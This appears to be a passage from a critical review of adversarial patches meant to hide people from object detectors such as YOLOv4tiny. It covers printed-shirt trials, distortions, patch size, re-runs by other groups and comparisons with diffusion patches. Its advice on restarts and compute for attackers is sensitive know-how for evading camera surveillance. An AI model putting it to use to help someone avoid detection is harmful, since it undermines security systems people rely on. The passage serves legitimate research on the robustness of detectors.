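They filmed a person in this shirt next to another person in an ordinary shirt, about two metres from the camera. Both moved one step back and forth and from side to side during the video. YOLOv4tiny, the detector used in the search, also processed the videos. The table gives the recall, which here means the percentage of cases in which the detector still found the person:

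| Setting | Ordinary shirt | Adversarial shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 100% | 23.80% |
| Living room | 100% | 24.49% |
| Hallway | 100% | 38.46% |
| Balcony | 100% | 44.33% |
| Grass | 100% | 43.14% |

The adversarial shirt averages 28.9% indoors and 43.7% outdoors. In their text, Hu and colleagues give 23.80% indoors and 43.14% outdoors, but these are the lowest values in each group. Hu and colleagues describe the outdoor settings as much more challenging. The light and the background changed between the videos, and perhaps the way the shirt hung did too, so we can't tell from the trial which of them weakened the patch.

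The recall values are not directly comparable with the digital AP, because recall depends on a single confidence threshold. The digital test also includes many people who appear much smaller than someone two metres from a camera.

A low recall doesn't necessarily let the wearer pass a camera unnoticed, because a security system may need only one detection. If detections in different frames were independent, the wearer would stay undetected for ten frames in a row about 7% of the time in the lab and 0.3% of the time on the balcony. The real chances are probably higher, because neighbouring frames are similar and misses tend to cluster. The longest period without a detection would better measure whether the wearer can pass unnoticed, but the paper gives only the recall.

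### Missing comparisons

The ordinary shirt shows that YOLOv4tiny could find a person in all five settings, but it doesn't show that the optimisation caused the drop in recall, because the two people differed in more than the patch. Filming each scene again with the shirts swapped would have removed this problem.

A shirt with an unoptimised BigGAN dog of the same size would be a better control. A detector could have trouble with any large picture of a dog on someone's chest, and the trial doesn't show whether the optimisation adds to that effect. In the digital test, even a plain grey patch lowers the AP considerably, though a printed picture may have a smaller effect than a pasted square because it follows the folds and shadows of the cloth.

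The trial also had no shirt with a pixel patch, so it can't show whether the loss of attack strength is the same in print as in the digital tests. Such a comparison was possible at the time, since *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2020) had already tested adversarial patterns on both printed posters and clothes.

No other detector processed the videos. In the digital test, the patch printed on the shirt is much weaker against YOLOv4 and works little better than a grey patch against Faster R-CNN. The shirt might therefore have little effect on a camera system with a different detector. Two metres is also close for a surveillance camera, which often looks down at people from several metres away. The paper doesn't specify the camera, the number of frames or the confidence threshold, all of which another group would need to repeat the trial.

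### Simulated distortions

Hu and colleagues studied some of the physical changes separately by simulating them on the INRIA photographs. For each distortion, they compared a patch optimised without any distortions with one optimised under that distortion. The table gives the AP on YOLOv4tiny in percent:

| Distortion | Optimised without it, tested with it | Optimised with it, tested with it | Optimised with it, tested without any |
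|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.67 | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| Rotation within the image plane | 13.42 | 10.16 | 15.11 |
| Random shift of position | 30.15 | 31.63 | 10.77 |
| Creases | 12.77 | 15.03 | 8.65 |
| Rotation out of the image plane | 26.25 | 27.77 | 10.40 |
| Random covering | 34.92 | 37.25 | 15.85 |
| Blur | 12.92 | 15.07 | 13.18 |
| All of them | 63.37 | 60.44 | 14.99 |

In the first column of results, the patch becomes much less effective when it is partly covered, shifted or turned away from the camera. Each of these changes raises the AP by 18 to 26 percentage points, while creases, blur and rotation within the image plane each add only 4 or 5. All these values come from the same patch, so a lucky starting code can't explain the differences. Shifting matters less for a T-shirt, where the print stays on the chest, than for a piece of cardboard that someone carries.

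With all the distortions applied at once, the AP is 63.37%, close to the 64.74% for an undistorted grey patch and above the 59.66% for a white one. The patch may therefore have lost most of its effect beyond covering the person, although a grey patch that is shifted and partly covered would probably give a higher AP than an undistorted one. Hu and colleagues don't report that test.

Including a distortion in the search did little to help. Including rotation within the image plane lowered the AP from 13.42% to 10.16%, but including any of the other five distortions on its own raised it by between 1.5 and 2.3 points. Including all the distortions together lowered the AP from 63.37% to 60.44%.

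These differences are all smaller than the standard deviation between starting codes in Hu and colleagues' repetitions, so they do not support firm conclusions. Several patches for each distortion would be needed to show that preparing for rotation helps or that preparing for creases does harm.

Another odd result is that the patch optimised under rotation leaves a lower AP when rotated (10.16%) than when upright (15.11%), although random rotations normally include angles close to upright. The starting code can't explain the difference, because both values are for the same patch. Hu and colleagues don't discuss this result.

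### Is the latent space too small?

Hu and colleagues suggest that the GAN's latent space might be too limited to contain a patch that withstands all the distortions. This may partly explain the high AP with all of them combined, but it can't explain why preparing for a single distortion made some patches worse.

On creased test images, the patch optimised without creases lowers AP to 12.77%, while the patch optimised with them lowers it only to 15.03%. Both patches came from the same generator, so if the searches also used the same class and norm threshold, the search with creases could have found the better patch. It found neither that patch nor one as good. The same argument applies to shifts, covering, blur and rotation out of the image plane. The search may have got stuck or started from a poor code, or it may have found a patch that suits the training photographs but not the test photographs.

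Random distortions make the search harder. Each update depends on the distortions in one batch of photographs, so the gradient changes more from step to step. A patch that works when its left half is covered may also need different features from one that works when its right half is covered, so an update that helps in one batch can undo the progress of another.

Pixel patches have a similar problem, although their search can reach any arrangement of pixels. *DePatch* (2024) compares several patches on the INRIA test photographs, with and without simulated physical changes. The patch by Thys and colleagues and AdvTexture, a pattern for clothing, work well without these changes but lose much of their strength under any of them. The paper attributes this to "self-coupling", meaning the parts of a patch depend on one another, so damage to a small part can disable the whole. The paper's own patches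 lose noticeably less strength. How the search handles damage therefore matters, as well as the range of images available to it.

An experimenter could test Hu and colleagues' explanation directly by running a latent search and a pixel search, each with and without the same distortions and from several starting points. If the latent space is too limited, the gap between the two searches' results should be larger with the distortions than without them.

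### The size of the patch

A larger patch gives the attacker more of the image to control. Hu and colleagues measured this on YOLOv4tiny by changing the patch's scale relative to the person. They also divided the people in the test photographs by how much of the image their bounding box covers:

| Patch scale | AP, all people | AP, box covers up to 20% of the image | AP, box covers more than 20% |
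|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.04 | 94.82 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 74.60 | 75.48 | 55.17 |
| 0.15 | 36.82 | 36.50 | 44.83 |
| 0.2 | 17.27 | 16.91 | 27.59 |
| 0.25 | 5.92 | 5.39 | 21.98 |
| 0.3 | 1.64 | 1.41 | 13.50 |

As the patch shrinks from a scale of 0.3 to 0.1, the AP rises from 1.64% to 74.60%, and at 0.05 the patch has almost no effect. If the scale refers to length and 0.2 corresponds to the 40 × 30 cm print, an A4 sheet has a scale of about 0.15. Switching from the T-shirt print to A4 would then raise the AP from about 17% to 37%. Patch size can therefore matter more than the choice of generator or detector loss.

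Part of this effect comes from the patch hiding some of the person, but the experiment didn't include a grey patch at each scale to measure how much. A patch covering 20% of the bounding box left an AP of 17.27% here but 8.67% in the main experiment. The reason for the difference isn't clear, though Hu and colleagues may have used another patch or other settings.

They conclude that people who appear larger are harder to hide. This holds at five of the six scales, but at a scale of 0.1 the large people are easier to hide than the others. The evidence is also thin. Three AP values for large people, 27.59%, 44.83% and 55.17%, equal 8, 13 and 16 divided by 29, so the test photographs probably contain only 29 people of this size. With so few, a handful of changed detections can shift the AP noticeably.

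The scale describes how much of the body the patch covers, which stays the same as someone walks away from the camera because the person and the shirt shrink together. However, the patch takes up fewer pixels, and the camera captures less of its detail. A good result for small people in the INRIA photographs doesn't fully test the effect of this loss, because the program pastes a clean patch into the finished photograph. A printed patch would also have gone through the camera's lens, sensor and image processing.

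### The physical claim for BBNP

The evidence for printed latent patches made without gradients is weaker. In the first version of their paper, Lapid and colleagues claim in the abstract that BBNP works physically as well as digitally, and write in the conclusion that real-world tests showed that printed patches can conceal people.

The tests of printed patches consist of photographs taken by one of the researchers. In the photographs without a patch, Tiny-YOLOv3 and Tiny-YOLOv4 both detect the person in low and bright light. In the photographs with one, the patch hides the person from Tiny-YOLOv3 in both kinds of light and from Tiny-YOLOv4 in low light. The paper has no example of a patch tested against Tiny-YOLOv4 in bright light. It also doesn't report a success rate, the distance or the camera used, and it has no printed control patch.

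The later version presents a digital evaluation on five detectors and leaves real-world tests to future work. It lists the patch's size and material, movement and changes in lighting among its limitations. The earlier photographs show that concealment worked at least a few times, so the revision doesn't mean that the printed patches failed. But because the photographs are a selection of successes, they can't show how often concealment works.

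Doan and colleagues' printed flower patches had a high success rate on video, but against image classifiers rather than detectors.

### Tests with a screen and cardboard figures

Bagley and colleagues developed a way to compare patches under controlled physical conditions. They placed a digital screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures of six celebrities in a laboratory with fixed lighting. The screen could show one patch after another without changing the figure's pose or the patch's position. They used a black screen and a patch of random noise as controls.

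The tests covered distances from 2 to 9 metres, horizontal viewing angles from −45 to 45 degrees and vertical angles from −20 to 20 degrees. Each patch's result was the detector's highest score in each video frame, averaged over the frames. Unlike recall, this average doesn't depend on a confidence threshold.

The patches in the test were pixel patches made for YOLOv2. One was made with Thys and colleagues' method, and two others had many small areas of uniform colour, a design meant to survive colour mixing. The new patches lowered the score more at most distances and angles. All the optimised patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away, but the results varied widely between neighbouring distances.

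Detection also became less certain at greater distances even when there was no adversarial patch. Without a control, someone testing a patch at 9 metres could therefore attribute errors to it that the detector would make anyway. This is another reason to include an ordinary printed dog in any long-distance test of Hu and colleagues' shirt.

Bagley and colleagues also tested printed patches on detectors other than YOLOv2, but considered the results too weak to report. When people carrying the patches moved or turned, the detector still found those people in most cases. This suggests that a short trial with people facing the camera, like Hu and colleagues', makes a patch look more effective than it would be in everyday use.

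Testing a patch on a screen leaves out the printer's colours and the folds of the cloth, and the screen produces its own light, so the results can't replace a T-shirt trial. But the same equipment could compare a latent patch, a pixel patch and an unoptimised image of a dog at many distances without printing a shirt for each.

### Other printed patches and shirts

D'Urso and colleagues tested latent patches physically, but against traffic-sign detection. Several recent trials with people used patches made by other methods. These trials could serve as models for a larger trial of a latent patch, but their success rates don't apply to latent patches.

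*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a test of printed 24 × 24 cm patches, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, even closer than the people were in Hu and colleagues' trial. With 20 trials, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so small differences between distances could be due to chance.

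*Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (2024) generates a pattern from a text description and repeats it across the front and back of a long-sleeved T-shirt, so it covers much more of the body. The trial took place in a lobby, in a hallway, in a woodland and on a lawn. In each place, the wearer faced the camera, turned their back, stood sideways and waved. Each posture in each place provided 300 frames, for a total of 4,800.

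On average, the wearer escaped detection in 94.14% of frames, compared with about 65% for Hu and colleagues' shirt, averaged over its five settings. The larger pattern may explain much of the difference, since part of the pattern remains visible from the side, but the detectors and scenes also differ. The comparison in this trial was again a person in regular clothing, so the effect of an ordinary pattern of the same size is unknown.

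Wang and colleagues tested their diffusion-based patches on a wider range of people and places. They printed nine T-shirts and collected 1,131 photographs with 20 participants in places such as a laboratory, a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. The number of people in each photograph ranges from one to more than ten. They report that the shirts were effective against YOLOv5s and give its results at several confidence thresholds, which Hu and colleagues did not do for their recall figures. The dataset also marks the position of every person and patch, so other researchers can test different detectors on the same photographs without reprinting the shirts.

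## Results when other groups re-run the method

Hu and colleagues' patch has become a standard baseline, and many later papers report an AP for it, but some copy the figures instead of re-running the method. *AdvART* (Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues, 2023) lists the patch's AP on five YOLO detectors, and all five values match Hu and colleagues' to the last digit. So do the five values in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). A new search would almost never reproduce these values exactly, because changing the starting latent code alone shifts the AP by several points.

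Other papers mix copies with new tests. *Diffusion to Confusion* adds three detectors to those in the original experiment, and so does *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPatch*, another version of *BadPatch*, tested the latent patch on eleven detectors. Zheng and colleagues included the method in their benchmark of defences. The table lists the new digital results, with an asterisk where the researchers propose a competing attack:

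| Detector | Photographs | Result with the latent patch | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, YOLOv7tiny, Deformable DETR | INRIA | AP 38.19%, 29.20%, 55.85% | *Diffusion to Confusion** |
| YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLOv9 | INRIA | AP 19.83%, 25.47%, 24.12% | *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models** |
| YOLOv4tiny | INRIA | AP 13.7%, success rate 78.9% | Wang and colleagues* |
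| YOLOv4tiny | MPII | AP 17.3%, success rate 73.4% | Wang and colleagues* |
| YOLOv4tiny | COCO | AP 25.1%, success rate 63.9% | Wang and colleagues* |
| Ten other detectors | INRIA | Success rate 17.5% to 74.2% | Wang and colleagues* |
| Detectors in a defence benchmark | INRIA and COCO | AP 73.48% | Zheng and colleagues |

Only the last row comes from researchers who had no attack of their own to promote, and it is by far the worst result for the latent patch.

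### Different starting codes, different patches

In *AdvART*, Guesmi and colleagues show the results of several searches with BigGAN and StyleGAN, each from a different starting code. The final pictures differ greatly, and some are not realistic. The gallery doesn't give a failure rate, and Guesmi and colleagues had a reason to show failures because they were proposing an alternative method, which optimises pixels and penalises differences from a chosen picture. *DAP* shows six more failed BigGAN patches, but it shares three authors with *AdvART*, so the two papers are not independent. However, Hu and colleagues' own repetitions also gave patches of varying strength.

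Such variation is normal for a non-convex loss, which has several separate valleys. A loss with one latent coordinate shows the effect:

$$L(z) = (z^2-1)^2 + 0.3z + 0.4$$

The loss has one valley at $z \approx -1.04$, where it is 0.09, and another at $z \approx 0.96$, where it is 0.69. The hilltop between them is at $z \approx 0.08$. Gradient descent with small steps only moves downhill, so a search that starts to the right of the hilltop ends in the worse valley. If the starting value comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens in 47% of searches. More updates don't help, because the gradient at the bottom of either valley is zero.

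The real loss depends on 120 coordinates and is computed through two large nonlinear networks, the generator and the detector. A search that starts from a brown dog facing left may find a better fur pattern nearby, while the strongest patch shows a white dog facing right. If every small change towards the white dog temporarily raises the loss, gradient descent is unlikely to reach it. The random choice of photographs in each batch can push the code past a small rise in the loss, but not reliably past a large one.

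#### The cost of restarts

An attacker who keeps the best result from several searches still has to run all of them. With Hu and colleagues' settings, one search processes 614 photographs in each of 1,000 epochs, which takes 614,000 forward and backward passes through the detector. Ten searches take more than six million passes.

The number of searches depends on how often one succeeds. If a share $p$ of them gives a patch that is both natural and strong, a 95% chance of at least one success requires

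$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

searches. This is 5 for a success rate of 50%, 9 for 30% and 29 for 10%. Someone also has to look at the results, because the loss doesn't measure naturalness.

Hu and colleagues' three repetitions had a mean AP of 14.95% and a standard deviation of 4.44 points. If results follow a normal distribution with these values, the lowest AP from five searches would be about 9.8% on average, and the lowest from ten about 8.1%, which is close to the 8.67% in their main experiment. Three repetitions are too few for an accurate estimate, but they suggest that a moderate number of restarts could be enough to find a patch about as effective as the published one.

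An attacker can save compute by starting ten searches, stopping them all after 100 epochs and continuing only the best one. That takes 1,900 epochs instead of 10,000. It works only if the early ranking predicts the final one, and a code that lowers the loss quickly could still lead to an unnatural picture. The attacker should also choose the best search using photographs outside the test set, or its AP will look better than it would on new photographs.

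Restarts also affect how fair a comparison is when other groups use the attack as a baseline. *DAP* reports an AP of 47.57% for its re-run on YOLOv3 at the default threshold, while Hu and colleagues report 34.93%. A single unlucky starting code could explain much of the difference. If researchers run the baseline once but tune their own method and show its best patch, the comparison favours their method even if every number is correct.

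*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports that four random seeds gave similar curves and comparable final APs for its own pixel patch on YOLOv5. The pixel search may therefore be less sensitive to its starting point than Hu and colleagues' GAN search, but the two methods also use different losses and training schedules. Running the same test on both kinds of patch would show whether the generator causes the difference.

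Naturalness ratings vary as well. In Hu and colleagues' surveys, between 62.5% and 75% of participants judged the latent patches natural. In a survey of 114 people for *Diffusion to Confusion*, 14.03% did, compared with 69.29% for a diffusion patch. These percentages match 16 and 79 votes out of 114, so each probably describes a single picture. In Guesmi and colleagues' survey, 20 participants gave latent patches an average score of 47.75% and the group's own patches 94.45%. The search can produce both convincing and distorted dogs, so the choice of picture can determine a survey's result.

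### Comparisons with diffusion patches

*Diffusion to Confusion*, which uses a diffusion model instead of a GAN, reports stronger patches than Hu and colleagues' on the detectors used for the search. But averaged over nine detectors, the GAN patch made for YOLOv4tiny reduces AP to 36.99%, while the nine diffusion patches made for a single detector are all weaker, reducing it to between 38.35% and 55.28%. Only the diffusion patch made for all nine detectors together is stronger than the GAN patch on average.

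The fairest comparison in that experiment is with the diffusion patch made for YOLOv4tiny, because Hu and colleagues also used that detector to make the latent patch. The diffusion patch is stronger on five detectors and the latent patch on four. For example, the diffusion patch lowers the AP on YOLOv2 by 12 points more, while the latent patch lowers it on YOLOv4 by 22 points more. With only one patch per method, either difference could come from the particular image rather than the method.

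Chen and colleagues trained their own diffusion model on about 5,000 pictures of cats. In their comparison with Hu and colleagues' published figures, diffusion did better on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, and the GAN did better on YOLOv3tiny, YOLOv4tiny and YOLOv4. But Chen and colleagues report two values for their own patch on YOLOv4, 19.34% in one table and 26.34% in another. With the lower value, diffusion would do better on three of the five detectors instead of two.

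They also report that the detector labels their patch as a cat, while detectors don't recognise the dog in a GAN patch. This could mean that the diffusion patch keeps more features of a real animal. The label doesn't measure how natural the picture looks to people, since the detector also labelled Thys and colleagues' accidental teddy bear as a teddy bear.

Wang and colleagues tested the latent patch and a patch from *Diffusion to Confusion* under the same conditions, along with their own. Since they compete with both earlier methods, they had little reason to favour one over the other. All three patches target YOLOv4tiny, and the success rate presumably means the share of people whom the detector misses at a confidence threshold of 0.5:

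| Photographs | Latent patch | Patch from *Diffusion to Confusion* | Wang and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 78.9% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| MPII | 73.4% | 73.3% | 75.9% |
| COCO | 63.9% | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| Collected from the internet | 82.1% | 79.4% | 85.8% |

The latent patch does at least as well as the older diffusion patch on all four collections. The order is the same when measured by AP. This reverses the result in *Diffusion to Confusion*, where the diffusion patch was 0.2 points ahead on YOLOv4tiny.

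Wang and colleagues' lead on INRIA is only 0.2 points and required a second round of optimisation. After one round, their success rate was 75.5%, compared with 78.9% for the latent patch, although their AP was already better (12.3% compared with 13.7%, where lower means a stronger attack). The second round reduced the picture's automatically scored similarity to a text description of the original from 77.6% to 69.4%. However, their patches have irregular outlines, which puts them at a disadvantage. In their controls, square random noise hid 26.9% of people from YOLOv4tiny, while irregular noise of the same area hid 20.7%.

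The same experiment casts doubt on the comparison in *AdvART*. Guesmi and colleagues report an AP of 8.81% for their patch on YOLOv4tiny, about the same as the latent patch's 8.67%, and argue that the GAN patch benefits from being optimised and tested without distortions. In Wang and colleagues' test, the *AdvART* patch has a success rate of 33.9% on that detector, slightly below the 36.9% for an unoptimised picture. Wang and colleagues may have run the method badly, but the result shows how much the outcome can change when people other than a method's developers test it.

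### Mode collapse or poor local optima?

Mode collapse is a failure of GAN training in which the generator turns many different codes into the same few pictures. For example, a generator trained on a hundred dog breeds might draw only three of them. *Diffusion to Confusion* claims that diffusion avoids the serious mode collapse of other generators. Chen and colleagues list mode collapse and unstable training among the problems of Hu and colleagues' approach. Neither paper measures the variety of BigGAN's pictures or of the patches found with it.

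Hu and colleagues' search can't cause mode collapse in the generator, because it never changes the generator's weights. Unstable training could matter only before the attack, when someone else trained the GAN. If the generator lost some variety then, the range of possible patches would be narrower. Researchers could test this by comparing thousands of random BigGAN dog images with the dog photos in ImageNet.

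In Guesmi and colleagues' gallery, different starting codes lead to very different patches, which suggests that the generator had not undergone mode collapse. If it had, different codes should often lead to nearly the same patch. Some of the pictures are poor, but that is a separate problem from a lack of variety.

The two explanations also predict different behaviour at the end of a failed search. The latent gradient is $J_G^{\top}\nabla_P L$, where $J_G$ describes how the patch responds to changes in the code. In a collapsed region, changing the code hardly changes the patch, so the entries of $J_G$ are close to zero. At a poor local optimum, the patch still responds to the code, but no small change lowers the loss. A researcher could tell the two apart by adding small random changes to the final code and measuring how much the patch changes.

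An experiment in *Diffusion to Confusion* supports the second explanation. In each update, its method adds noise to the current patch and lets the diffusion model remove it. When the noise was less than about 30% of the full schedule, the results resembled those of Hu and colleagues' direct search. Adding noise up to about half of the schedule gave better pictures, and the paper suggests that the randomness gives the search more directions to explore. The generator was the same at both noise levels, so mode collapse can't explain the difference. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison relies on four patches and an automatic similarity score.

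Pavlitskaya and colleagues' black patches probably came from latent codes far outside the region used in training, though they may look like mode collapse because many codes could end in the same black square. Limiting the latent code addresses the problem of codes leaving that region, while restarts or added randomness address poor local optima.

### Newer detectors

Hu and colleagues' original experiment went no further than YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues found that the latent patch made for YOLOv4tiny also had some effect on newer YOLO versions and on two transformer detectors, DETR and the related but faster RT-DETR. The table gives success rates on INRIA, in percent, for this patch and two pixel patches. The T-SEA patch was made with a method designed for transfer and also targets YOLOv4tiny, while Thys and colleagues' patch was made for YOLOv2.

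| Detector | Latent patch | Thys and colleagues | T-SEA | Unoptimised picture | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4tiny | 78.9 | 69.0 | 56.8 | 36.9 | 30.0 |
| YOLOv5s | 41.4 | 53.4 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 15.5 |
| YOLOv7tiny | 17.5 | 20.7 | 26.6 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| YOLOv10s | 33.4 | 35.1 | 61.1 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| YOLOv12s | 22.0 | 30.6 | 62.1 | 17.4 | 12.3 |
| DETR | 41.5 | 36.7 | 36.3 | 33.6 | 34.4 |
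| RT-DETR | 48.3 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 27.3 | 16.5 |

The latent patch works better than the grey one on every detector here, but the ordinary picture is a stricter control. The latent patch does no better than the ordinary picture on YOLOv7tiny, and beats it by less than 5 points on YOLOv12s. T-SEA hides more than 60% of people from YOLOv10s and YOLOv12s, so patches made for YOLOv4tiny can work on these detectors.

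The latent patch does surprisingly well against RT-DETR, where the share of people it hides is 21 percentage points higher than for the ordinary picture and 16 points higher than for T-SEA. Averaged over the ten detectors that were not the target, including four not shown in the table, the success rate is 44.1% for T-SEA, 36.3% for the latent patch, 25.7% for the ordinary picture and 17.7% for grey.

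The transfer results in *Diffusion to Confusion* vary by detector. The latent patch lowers the AP by 36 points more than an unoptimised picture does on YOLOv5s, and by 13 points more on Deformable DETR. On YOLOv7tiny, random noise lowers the AP to 48.81%, further than the unoptimised picture does, and the latent patch lowers it by another 20 points.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports APs of 19.83%, 25.47% and 24.12%, which suggest that the attack is stronger when it targets the newer detector directly. The older figures in the same row are Hu and colleagues' results for patches made for each detector, so the new figures probably also come from patches made for the detector being tested. A pixel patch made with Thys and colleagues' method lowers AP to 13.39%, 16.24% and 15.78%, so the GAN patch is weaker by 6 to 9 points. The experiment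 doesn't include a grey patch or an ordinary picture, so it can't separate the effect of optimising the patch from the effect of covering part of the person.

### The weak result in the defence benchmark

In Zheng and colleagues' test without a defence, the GAN patches left the detector with an AP of 73.48%, about the same as a plain grey patch did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Patches made with the diffusion method from *Diffusion to Confusion* were almost as weak, leaving an AP of 71.23%, while three pixel methods left between 33.89% and 44.41%. Both methods that search a generator's images therefore did much worse than in the papers that introduced them.

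Transfer alone is unlikely to explain this. Hu and colleagues' YOLOv4tiny patch left an average AP of 36.99%, even though most of the detectors tested were not its target. The searches may have stopped at poor patches, or the benchmark may place or scale patches differently. The benchmark also contains 94 patches from 13 attacks and 11 detectors, fewer than the 143 possible combinations, so the averages for different attacks may cover different detectors. It is also unclear how well Lapid and colleagues ran the baseline in their comparison on L-DETR, where white-box attacks probably failed.

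### How far the settings differ

Wang and colleagues resize images to 640 × 640 pixels, while Hu and colleagues use 416 × 416. A person covers more pixels in the larger input, which can make detection easier but also preserves more of the patch's detail. Both groups use a patch scale of 0.2, but these values are comparable only if both groups define scale the same way. In Guesmi and colleagues' tests of their own patch, changing the scale from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the AP from 55.7% to 8.81%, which is larger than the difference between most of the competing methods.

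The choice of which people to patch can also affect the result. Hu and colleagues' program pastes the patch onto people whom the detector finds in the clean photograph. A program that uses human labels instead leaves unlabeled people unpatched. The detector may still detect them, which makes the patch look weaker in any measure that counts them.

The AP depends on the choice of reference boxes, even when the detector's output is identical. Suppose a photograph has ten labelled people, and the detector finds eight of them without a patch and four with one. If there are no false boxes, the AP with the patch is 40% against the human labels and 50% against the clean detections. The first figure is lower because it also counts as misses the two people the detector didn't find without the patch.

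The MPII results show how much absolute AP values can differ between papers. Hu and colleagues report an AP of 0.51% for a patch made with INRIA photographs, while Wang and colleagues report 17.3% for a latent patch against the same detector. Hu and colleagues used 329 test photographs, and Wang and colleagues drew 569 at random. The difference between two papers' APs is therefore weak evidence of which attack is stronger. Comparisons within a single re-test are more reliable if the researchers ran every method themselves and gave each a similar number of restarts.
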